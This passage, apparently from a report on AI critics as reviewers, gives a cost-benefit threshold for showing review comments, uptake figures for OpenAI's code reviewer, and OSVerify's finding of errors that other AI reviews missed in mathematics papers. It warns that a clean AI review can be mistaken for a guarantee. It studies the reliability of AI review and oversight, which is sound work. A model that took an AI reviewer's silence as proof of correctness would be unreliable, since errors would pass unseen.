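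$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0$$

Suppose missing a real bug would waste 60 minutes later, and a false alarm wastes 5 minutes beyond the time spent checking it. If checking takes 10 minutes, a comment is worth showing when it is at least 23% likely to be right. If checking takes 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 54%. This effect of checking time helps explain why a face detector should mark nearly everything, while OpenAI chose to let its code reviewer miss some bugs to raise fewer false alarms.

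OpenAI runs this reviewer on every proposed change to its own code, and programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That suggests many of the comments are useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer misses, or how many bugs the programmers would have found without it.

AI critics can now help experts review work at the edge of their own knowledge. An expert can often confirm one specific error in a proof much faster than they could check the whole proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents OSVerify, an AI system that first proposes possible mistakes and then separately tests whether each is real, so that experts spend less time on false alarms. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematics papers that OpenAI had released. Experts confirmed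 the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the papers' main conclusions still held.

A critic's review is harder to interpret when it finds no errors. For one proof in the same notes, OSVerify found a major error that an AI reviewer had missed. GPT-6 Pro, an OpenAI model, repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found no problems. OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof again. Trębacz and colleagues warn that programming teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.
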